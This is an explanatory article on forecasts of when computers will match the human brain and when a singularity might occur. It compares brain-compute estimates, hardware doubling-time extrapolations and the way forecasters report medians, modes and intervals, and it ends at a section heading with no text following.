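# Forecast dates for brain-equivalent computers and the singularity, and how much their disagreement should count

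## What the forecast dates refer to

Since the 1960s, mathematicians, roboticists, philosophers and AI researchers have tried to predict when computers will match or surpass the human mind. Their dates run from the end of the twentieth century to well past 2100. The dates vary partly because forecasters disagree about technology, and partly because they are predicting different events and can use a single year to express different claims about probability.

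### Three events

Brain-equivalent hardware is a computer whose processing speed matches an estimate of what the human brain's work requires. Forecasters usually try to predict when such a computer will sell for the price of a desktop. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) expected this in the 2020s. These forecasts cover only speed and price, not software. Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do the intellectual work people do. The singularity, in its loosest sense, is a point after which technological change is too fast or too strange for people today to foresee.

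Cheap hardware might not lead to human-level AI, and human-level AI might not lead to the singularity. Each step needs its own argument, but popular accounts tend to assume that one follows from the other.

Moravec expected brain-equivalent computers to exist for years before AI researchers could afford one, so powerful hardware could exist without human-level AI. He estimated that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power and that their successors a decade later would exceed it. He doubted that anyone would use these machines to imitate a person, because they cost tens of millions of dollars, scientists needed them for physical simulations, and human workers were plentiful. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected software to cause further delay. He thought self-aware machines would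 probably appear only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain, because writing the software would take false starts and experiment.

The order could also reverse. Vinge mentioned, as a far-fetched possibility, a human-equivalent mind running slowly on weaker hardware. In a less far-fetched case, an AI could do people's work from a large data centre while desktop computers are still slower than the brain.

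Whether very capable AI would lead to a singularity is disputed. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) objected that the first need not lead to the second, because an AI might excel at AI research and still stall in other fields, for example if nobody can collect enough data in them. Tadepalli considered such a bottleneck plausible but did not claim to have shown that it exists. Even so, the possibility means that evidence about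 automated AI research cannot by itself establish when a singularity would happen.

A singularity might not need human-level AI. Vinge listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence, and only one was a computer that is intelligent in its own right. The others were large networks of computers and their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. He thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely an easier route than pure AI.

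Human-level AI has the least settled threshold of the three events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI mainly as systems that match or beat people at most economically valuable work across many fields. A 2023 survey of AI researchers, which the report cites, used a stricter test, that machines outperform humans at every task, and the median answer was 2047. In the same survey, the median for "full automation of labor", which sounds like much the same milestone, was 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues add that wording alone can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. They also report that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data, so agreeing on definitions would reduce the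 disagreement but not end it.

### What "singularity" means

The term "singularity" predates the forecasts. Vinge quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever faster technological progress and the approach of "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge interprets von Neumann as still thinking of ordinary progress.

Vinge himself used "singularity" to mean a point beyond which people can no longer predict the future. Animals adapt at the pace of natural selection, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A greater-than-human intelligence would run such experiments faster still, and Vinge expected the resulting break to be as deep as the one between humans and other animals. Forecasting models built on human history would then stop working. He reported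 that science-fiction writers had already met this problem, because careful extrapolation soon led them to a future they could not describe.

The statistician I. J. Good, whose 1965 argument Vinge quotes, centered his argument on a feedback loop. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The inventor Ray Kurzweil emphasized accelerating change. He argued that advances in technology speed up further advances, and that this growth follows smooth exponential curves that forecasters can use to predict dates.

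In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky separated views of the singularity into three schools and gave each a core claim and a strong claim. The core claims are that change feeds on itself, that smarter-than-human minds would make the future much stranger, and that such minds could improve themselves. These claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Anyone who extends today's growth curves past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe the year 2099 assumes that the future stays predictable, contrary to the strong form of Vinge's view. They also assume that progress keeps its old pace, but under the strong form of Good's view it becomes much faster once machines do the thinking.

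A singularity date marks different events under different definitions. Under Vinge's, it marks the creation of a greater-than-human intelligence by any route. Under Good's, it marks the start of a self-sustaining loop in which each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. No point stands out on a smooth exponential curve, so a forecaster who works from accelerating change has to choose a level and call that the singularity. Yudkowsky mentions another definition, from an old list of questions and answers by the Extropians, a futurist movement. It places the singularity at the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it slows down, and he objected that nothing follows from defining it that way.

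In practice the categories overlap. An archived Wikipedia article, *Technological singularity*, gives Kurzweil's date as about 2045 and notes that he and Vinge both define the event through the creation of superintelligence. Their dates are therefore closer to rival answers to the same question than Yudkowsky's scheme suggests.

Vinge was unusually specific about his dates. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and a forecast of "within thirty years" can be repeated indefinitely. So Vinge named calendar years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He based this window largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and as of December 2026 it has four years left. He did not say how confident he was in it. A miss would count more heavily against him if he was 95% confident than if he was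 80% confident.

Vinge also allowed that the singularity might never happen. He wrote that if single neurons compute far more than most researchers then believed, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s because engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. The world would then have some very powerful computers but no runaway improvement. A forecast given as a range of years omits this outcome unless the forecaster assigns it a separate probability.

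### A forecast as a spread of probabilities

A full forecast assigns a probability to every possible date, including "never". Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 47% over later years and "never", with no later year above 8%. The most likely year, or mode, is 2027. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. It falls in 2030, because the total probability is 45% by the end of 2029 and 53% by the end of 2030. Both years describe the same beliefs, and the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the event won't happen in 2027.

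Probability distributions for AI dates usually have this lopsided shape. The event cannot happen in the past but might be delayed by decades, so the probability is concentrated in the near future and tapers off over later dates.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story of how superhuman AI might arrive, is the best-known case of readers mistaking a mode for a median. When it came out in April 2025, many readers took the title as the date the authors expected. The authors later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. For AGI, meaning AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, Daniel Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In Astral Codex Ten's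 *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggested that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four futures in five would move more slowly.

Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the work began and moved to 2028 before publication. The authors left the story's timeline unchanged, partly because 2027 was still his most likely year and partly because changing it would have been annoying.

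The way the story was written probably also made its dates earlier. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote one period, then the next, until they reached an ending. If an author picks the most likely next step each time, the full sequence will be faster than the most likely one, because delays are lopsided too. Ten steps that each most often take one month, but average two because a few take much longer, will take about twenty months in total rather than ten.

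This confusion affected press coverage. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved to December 2030. That is about two and a half years later than his earlier median, which the group places in the middle of 2028 because no month was given. Comparing the new median with the middle of 2027, the old most likely year, makes the delay look like three and a half years. The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had made comparisons of this kind. Some had compared the old most likely year with the date its new model produces when every input is set to its median value, which can differ noticeably from the median of the model's full range of results.

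Some forecasts give an interval as well as a single date, to show how uncertain the forecaster is. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Each author gave a median date and an 80% interval, which runs from the date by which they see a 10% chance of arrival to the date by which they see a 90% chance.

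| Author | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The early ends of the three intervals lie within five months of one another and the medians within about two years, but the late ends lie forty years apart. The forecasters are colleagues who share a model, and they disagree mostly about how long the wait could be if the event does not come soon. Replying to a reader, the AI Futures Project gave a reason for the long tail. It expects growth in computing power and in the human research workforce to slow over time, which spreads the remaining uncertainty over more years.

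Some forecasters give only the probability of arrival by a fixed date. The AI company Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that about a 6% chance. A figure like this does not determine the median arrival date, because many probability distributions are consistent with it. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-machine parity by 2040, and the AI Futures Project could later say only that this "maybe" meant a median of about 2070.

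The August forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and the November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Someone who expects governments or companies to slow the work could accept all of these forecasts and still expect later dates.

### Headline forecasts

The table below lists some of the most cited dates alongside recent ones. Its entry for the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) comes from *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which made the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. The figure for Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, comes from a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, so it is weaker evidence than the rest.

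| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | Machine that far surpasses all human intellectual activity | More probable than not by 2000 | Judgement |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Hardware trend |
| Moravec | 1998 | Brain-equivalent hardware in cheap machines | 2020s | Brain estimate and price trend |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Superhuman AI | By about 2033 | Brain estimate and hardware trend |
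| Kurzweil | 2005 | Singularity | About 2045 | Long-run growth curves |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines better than humans at every task | 2047 (median) | Survey |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Full automation of labor | 2116 (median) | Survey |
| Kokotajlo | April 2025 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 2028 (median) | Model and judgement |
| Lifland | April 2025 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 2031 (median) | Model and judgement |
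| Metaculus users | September 2026 | AGI | February 2033 (median) | Pooled forecasts |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Trends, model and judgement |

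## How much computing a human brain is worth

To predict when hardware will match the brain, a forecaster needs a target speed. Published targets run from about 10¹² (a trillion) operations per second to 10⁴³. They differ mostly because estimators disagree about what to count and how much of the brain's biology a computer would have to copy. Anatomy explains little of the spread. *Hostages* (2026), a paper that compares brains with artificial networks, reports that the brain has about 86 billion neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (the junctions where neurons signal to one another) and runs on roughly 20 watts, and few estimators would dispute those numbers.

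### Moravec's retina

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from one piece of nervous tissue instead of counting brain cells. He looked for tissue whose function a computer program could already perform, and worked out how much computing the program needed. He chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot-vision researchers had written programs for similar work.

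About a million nerve fibres run from the retina to the brain. Each carries the signal for one patch of the image and indicates an edge or a movement there. Moravec judged that the retina processes about ten such images a second, and that a robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. So:

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

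He estimated that the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. That gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec offered two checks on his estimate. The first was Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He rated its specialised chips as equal to a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was one thirtieth efficient at chess. But nobody had measured that efficiency. If the brain were worth 10¹⁷ instructions per second, the same match would imply an efficiency of about one part in 33,000. It is hard to say why that would be less plausible, since the brain did not evolve to play chess.

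Moravec's second check was memory. At one byte per synapse, the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold 100 million megabytes. Computers have usually had about one megabyte per MIPS, so that much memory implies about 100 million MIPS. This matches his estimate, but he assumed the one byte per synapse, and the ratio of memory to speed reflects what computer buyers find convenient.

The multiplication by 100,000 is more doubtful than the arithmetic before it. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith tested this step in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He compared the retina with the brain by several measures besides size. Even the difference in size is uncertain. Moravec worked from a retina weighing 0.02 grams, but the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar puts it at 0.4 grams, which cuts the ratio of brain to retina to about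 4,000.

| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | Whole brain, from Moravec's retina figure | Whole brain, from newer retina models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ |
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10¹² to 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁷ |

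The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg objected to scaling from the retina to the brain by volume, because the two differ in structure. He preferred to count neurons, which would lower Moravec's result by a factor of ten or more. Moravec replied that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, so counting cells is misleading. He also suggested that evolution may have perfected the retina more than the average piece of brain, because vision is so important. If so, his method overstates how much computing the brain requires.

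The last column of the table reflects a different objection, that the retina does more than detect edges and motion. It also anticipates movement, adapts to changes in lighting and signals when an expected flash fails to appear. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the firing of the retina's output cells. From two of these, Carlsmith calculated that the whole retina would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. He gave this estimate little weight because nobody has shown that the networks need to be so large, and he was unsure how to scale them up to a million cells. He also noted that EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts photographs into categories, needs only about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to process ten images a second. It works on larger images than the retina models do and performs a task well beyond the retina's, so it seems unlikely that the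 retina's basic job requires thousands of times more computing.

### Counting signals at synapses

Most other estimators multiply three numbers: how many synapses the brain has, how many signals cross each one per second, and how many operations each signal is worth. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle did this in 1989 and the physicist Max Tegmark in 2017.

| Estimate | Synapses | Signals per second at each | Operations per signal | Total per second |
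|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 1 | 10¹⁶ |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 | 10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Tegmark, 2017 | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1 | 10¹⁵ |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 100 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |

Bostrom's inputs multiply to 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded down. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise. He used Moravec's 10¹⁴ as a lower figure.

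The synapse counts in the table differ by a factor of ten and the firing rates by a factor of 2,000. There is good evidence for the lower firing rates. A neuron uses energy each time it fires, and the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the brain's energy supply lets neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fire an average of about 0.16 times a second. At 1.8 times a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Electrode recordings tend to show higher rates, perhaps because researchers pick up the most active cells and miss the silent ones. Putting Carlsmith's rates of 0.1 to 1 into Bostrom's formula gives 2.5 × 10¹⁴ to 2.5 × 10¹⁵, which removes most of the gap between Bostrom's upper figure and Moravec's estimate. Carlsmith did not rule out an average of 10 firings a second, which would raise the upper result tenfold.

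Kurzweil's estimates range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁹ calculations per second, mostly because he varied what the computer was supposed to achieve. In his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, he took 10¹⁶ as enough for "functional emulation of human intelligence" (quoted in Grace 2015). The same book contains estimates of 10¹⁴, from a model of how the brain locates sounds, and 10¹⁵, from a simulated patch of the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement. The cerebellum simulation used about 10⁴ calculations per second for each neuron, which Kurzweil multiplied by 10¹¹ neurons. He allowed 10¹⁹ for a simulation faithful enough to reproduce a particular personality, because he assumed 1,000 calculations for every signal at a synapse.

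### Imitating a function and simulating its cells

The highest estimates come from work on whole brain emulation, which aims to build a computer model that copies a brain's internal workings. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, which need only match the brain's outputs. An emulation must produce those outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail.

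The cost depends heavily on that level. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, multiplied the number of things the program would track by the operations each update takes and by the updates needed per second. Their main results were:

| What the program tracks | Number of items | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10⁸ groups, 10¹³ connections | 10¹⁵ |
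| Individual neurons that fire | 10¹¹ neurons, 10¹⁵ connections | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical state of each small section of a neuron | 10¹⁶ | 10²² |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁵ |
| Concentrations of proteins | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁶ |
| Individual molecules | 10²⁵ | 10⁴³ |

In an informal poll at a workshop on the subject, participants put the necessary level of detail somewhere between individual firing neurons and small molecules, or 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. People who attend such a workshop may not represent neuroscientists in general. The table is also rough. Carlsmith pointed out that its figure of 10¹⁸ for firing neurons does not fit the method, because 10¹⁵ connections updated 1,000 times a second, at 10 operations per update, would require 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

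Simulating a computer chip's parts can take far more computing than the chip itself does. The V100, a graphics processor that Carlsmith used as an example, has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. An investigator who did not understand the chip might allow one operation per transistor per tick and conclude that a replacement would need 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip actually delivers about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, some 200,000 times less. Programmers have also simulated, transistor by transistor, the 6502, a simple processor that runs at about a million ticks a second. The simulated chip ran a thousand times slower than the original, even on a modern machine with a clock a thousand times faster.

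Nobody knows whether brains allow savings on that scale, but some simplification clearly works. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a standard set of equations for the electrical currents in a neuron, takes about 1,200 operations per millisecond of simulated activity. Eugene Izhikevich, a computational neuroscientist, derived a simpler model from those equations that takes 13 operations and still reproduces at least as many of the firing patterns seen in real neurons. Moravec's figure is much lower still, at 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. He admitted this was probably too few to simulate an actual neuron, but his estimate was for efficient programs that imitate what a group of a thousand neurons does together.

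Bostrom saw a problem with using the lower figure. To replace a thousand-neuron group with a more efficient program, engineers have to know what the group does. If they can find that out only by first building a working brain model neuron by neuron, the efficient program will arrive after human-level AI and cannot help to produce it. An engineer who designs an AI from scratch would avoid this problem, but then the brain's wiring is a weaker guide to how much computing the AI needs.

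### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and asked what evidence the brain gives about how much computing power is enough for any mental task a person can do. This is a looser question than how much computing the brain "equals". He compared it to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by studying the only existing bridge. The study might show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design could use far fewer.

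Carlsmith's preferred method models the brain's mechanisms and focuses on the signals that cells send one another. If a model of a cell sends the right signals at the right times, it can leave out everything else that happens inside it. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 signals a second, he put the total at 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. At the low end he allowed one operation per signal, for adding the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. At the high end he allowed 100, to cover the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over time, with a margin for things he might have missed. Multiplying signals by operations gives the range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

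He then checked whether other processes would need more computing than he had allowed for. Deciding when each neuron fires takes 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, depending on the model, which for 10¹¹ neurons again gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. For learning, several experts suggested allowing about twice the computing of a network that does not learn, as in standard training methods for artificial networks. Other forms of signaling, such as hormone-like chemicals that diffuse between cells, are mostly slow or imprecise, so he judged that they would add little.

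The second method generalizes Moravec's approach of comparing brain regions with algorithms. Carlsmith also tried it on the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. His summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), starts from the 10¹⁰ FLOP/s that EfficientNet-B2 needs to classify ten images a second. In the middle case, he assumed that human-level recognition would need 100 times more computing, and that the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1% of the whole brain. Dividing gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. More extreme assumptions give results as low as 10¹³ or as high as 3 × 10¹⁷. Carlsmith called these inputs "very made-up", and they support little more than the claim that his main range is not wildly too low.

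The third method starts from the brain's energy use. By Landauer's principle, a law of physics, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could therefore perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Matching the brain could still require more than that, because the brain might use processes that erase few bits but would take many FLOP to imitate. Several of the experts were confident, however, that the requirement is far below the limit, and Carlsmith largely agreed.

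The fourth method estimates the brain's capacity to compute from its capacity to move signals. One may indicate the other because a processor sits idle if data cannot reach it, so a well-designed machine balances the two. AI Impacts (2015), a research group, treated each signal at a synapse as one step along a link in a network, a quantity that computer engineers already measure. It estimated that the brain performs 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ steps a second. Applying the ratio of FLOP/s to steps a second found in supercomputers, it got about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, though it had not investigated whether brains share that ratio. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, compared the brain's communication with that of a V100 GPU and got 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less.

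Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the human brain's performance, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s below 10%. He stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures. His estimates exclude the much larger amount of computation needed to train such a system.

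Two choices account for most of the remaining spread. The first is whether to count computation at a synapse while no signal is crossing it. Carlsmith counted only signals. Updating every synapse each millisecond takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, even if each update is simple, and this explains most of the gap between his central figure and Sandberg and Bostrom's entry for firing neurons. The second is how much computation to attribute to a single neuron. David Beniaguev and colleagues reported in 2020 that a seven-layer artificial network could closely predict the output of a detailed model of one cortical neuron. Running such a network for every neuron, at about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s each, would take 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. It is not known whether a smaller network could do the same job well enough.

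Some evidence also supports lower estimates. In local networks of thousands of neurons, the combined activity can vary in as few as ten or so independent ways, which suggests that a program could track the group's activity instead of each neuron's. Carlsmith found the arguments for lower estimates more convincing than those for higher ones, though he acknowledged that it is easier to show that a given amount of computing is enough than that it is necessary.

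### Instructions, signals and FLOP/s

These estimates use different units, which can't be converted exactly because an instruction may move or compare data without doing any arithmetic. Sandberg and Bostrom used data on past computers to fit a rule in which millions of FLOP/s equal 2.3 × MIPS^0.89. Grace applied it to Moravec's 100 million MIPS and got about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, a third of what a one-for-one conversion would give, which is a small error compared with the others.

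The conversion from bits to operations can matter more. Bostrom assumed that each signal carries five bits and counted every bit as an operation. Robert Freitas, who estimated in 1996 that the brain handles 10¹⁴ bits a second, divided by the 64 bits a supercomputer uses for each number and got roughly 10¹² FLOP/s. The same division would turn Bostrom's 2.5 × 10¹⁷ into 4 × 10¹⁵. The amount of work in a FLOP also varies with the precision of the numbers. Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough to represent synapses. Standard arithmetic uses 32 bits, and many chips run considerably faster at the lower precision.

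A signal at a synapse has no natural value in FLOP. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out that brains do not do floating-point arithmetic, so any such figure is a conversion. Counting one signal as one addition is a convention, and ordinary hardware may use more operations than that, since many programs also perform operations for synapses where nothing is happening.

A computer's rated speed is also a poor guide to whether it could hold a brain model in memory and move the data around fast enough. In 2005 Izhikevich simulated 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses on 27 ordinary processors, and one second of brain activity took 50 days to simulate. He could not store all the connections, so the program regenerated them each time it needed them. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory and the links between processors now limit simulations of mammal-sized brains more than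 raw processing power does. A machine could therefore meet a FLOP/s target and still be unable to run the brain model the target was based on.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have not narrowed the range. The highest new figure comes from *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), which puts the brain between 8.6 × 10¹⁶ and 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by one method, and at 6.24 × 10¹⁸ by another that starts from storage capacity. The first method multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 operations and by 1,000 to 2,000 firings a second. That firing rate is the fastest a neuron could reach, given the brief pause it needs after each firing. With Carlsmith's average rates, the same formula gives 8.6 × 10¹² to 8.6 × 10¹⁴, so the paper describes an upper limit that no living brain could sustain.

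*More than MACs* (2025) estimates the brain's energy efficiency at 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per second per watt. A 20-watt brain would therefore perform 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is well within Carlsmith's range for signals. Both calculations start from firing rates and synapse counts, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Other papers adopt or adjust an older figure. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, within a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, and says the question "has no canonical answer". Including the computation in dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals, and then the slower chemical processes would raise the figure by orders of magnitude. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* defers to Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, also starts from Carlsmith's figure and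 allows a factor of 100 either way, but it raises the central estimate to 10²⁴ FLOP per year, about 3 × 10¹⁶ per second, on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. Carlsmith thought the balance of evidence pointed in the other direction. Because so many of these numbers come from his report, a cluster of recent estimates around 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ should count as only slightly more evidence than the report itself.

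Better evidence would have to come from learning which biological details a working model can omit. Zanichelli and colleagues propose starting with small animals. They would record the structure, chemistry and activity of a single animal's nervous system, build a detailed model of it, and find out which features the model needs. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Models now reproduce some of its behaviours, but when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built one that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of conditions.

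## When a desktop computer matches that figure

A brain estimate becomes a date once the forecaster adds a price, the speed that this price buys today, and the doubling time of price-performance (computing speed per dollar). Moravec set the price at $1,000. The calculation is then:

date = start year + doubling time × log₂(required speed ÷ speed that $1,000 buys in the start year)

The logarithm is the number of times the speed has to double. If $1,000 buys a thousandth of the required speed, about ten doublings will close the gap, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The formula assumes that the doubling time stays constant.

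### Moravec's forecast, step by step

Moravec (1998) reported in *Power and Presence*, a book chapter from the same period as his forecast, that personal computers costing a few thousand dollars ran at over 100 MIPS (million instructions per second) in 1997. A starting speed of 100 MIPS per $1,000 is therefore slightly generous. Starting at a third of that speed would delay every date by 1.6 doubling times.

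Moravec's brain estimate of 100 million MIPS (10¹⁴ instructions per second) is a million times the starting speed, or 19.9 doublings away. He gave three doubling times from the history of computing: two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, 18 months in the 1980s, and 12 months in the late 1990s. The table shows the date each doubling time implies for his estimate and for others, counting one instruction as one operation.

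| Brain estimate, operations per second | Doublings from 1997 | 12 months each | 18 months each | 24 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 16.6 | 2014 | 2022 | 2030 |
| 10¹⁴ | 19.9 | 2017 | 2027 | 2037 |
| 10¹⁵ | 23.3 | 2020 | 2032 | 2044 |
| 10¹⁶ | 26.6 | 2024 | 2037 | 2050 |
| 10¹⁷ | 29.9 | 2027 | 2042 | 2057 |

Only the 18-month doubling time yields Moravec's "2020s". He wrote that suitable computers would appear in that decade "at the present rate", but he put that rate at one doubling every 12 months. His graph shows slower growth than that. Grace read it as reaching about 2.3 million MIPS per $1,000 in 2015, while yearly doubling from 100 MIPS would have reached 26 million. On the graph, computers match the brain around 2020, which implies an average of 14 months per doubling. Any steady doubling time from about 14 to 20 months puts the match in the 2020s.

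A tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by 3.3 doublings, or five years at 18 months per doubling. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ spans 13.3 doublings, or 20 years. Raising the buyer's budget from $1,000 to $10,000 brings the date forward by five years.

An error in the doubling time affects every doubling still needed. Raising the doubling time from 12 to 24 months delays Moravec's date by 20 years. At yearly doublings, multiplying his brain estimate by a million would cause the same delay. So in 1997 a forecaster had as much reason to worry about the hardware trend as about the brain estimate. The trend matters less as hardware approaches the target, because fewer doublings remain.

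### Reasons to trust the trend

Moravec knew that many engineers expected the trend to end. They had given similar warnings in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on chips were approaching 3 micrometres, barely larger than the wavelength of the light used to make them. Chipmakers then switched to shorter wavelengths, lowered voltages and found better insulators, and progress sped up. When the press carried new warnings in 1996, Moravec argued that laboratories again had solutions ready. He expected components based on quantum interference to start replacing ordinary transistors within about ten years, and thought they might shorten the doubling time further. That has not happened. The largest chip in NVIDIA's 2025 consumer range contains 92.2 billion transistors.

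A longer record supports a slower pace than Moravec's doubling every 12 months. The economist William Nordhaus (2001), in *The Progress of Computing*, found that computer performance grew by an average of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, which means a doubling every 19 months. At that rate, a desktop computer would match Moravec's brain estimate in 2028. Nordhaus also found perhaps a tenfold improvement in the century before the Second World War, whereas Moravec estimated a thousandfold gain between 1900 and 1940. This weakens Moravec's claim that growth had been accelerating since 1900, but it hardly affects his date, which depends on the pace after the war.

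By 2009 Moravec expected slower progress. In a passage that Grace quotes, he wrote that reductions in cost and size had "abated" since 1990 and that a home computer now ran at about 10,000 MIPS. That is a hundredfold gain in twelve years, or a doubling every 22 months. In 1998 he had expected chips of more than 100,000 MIPS within about a decade. He now thought closing the remaining gap would take "20 or 30 years", which implies doubling times of 18 to 27 months and a date between 2029 and 2039.

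### Why the published dates differ

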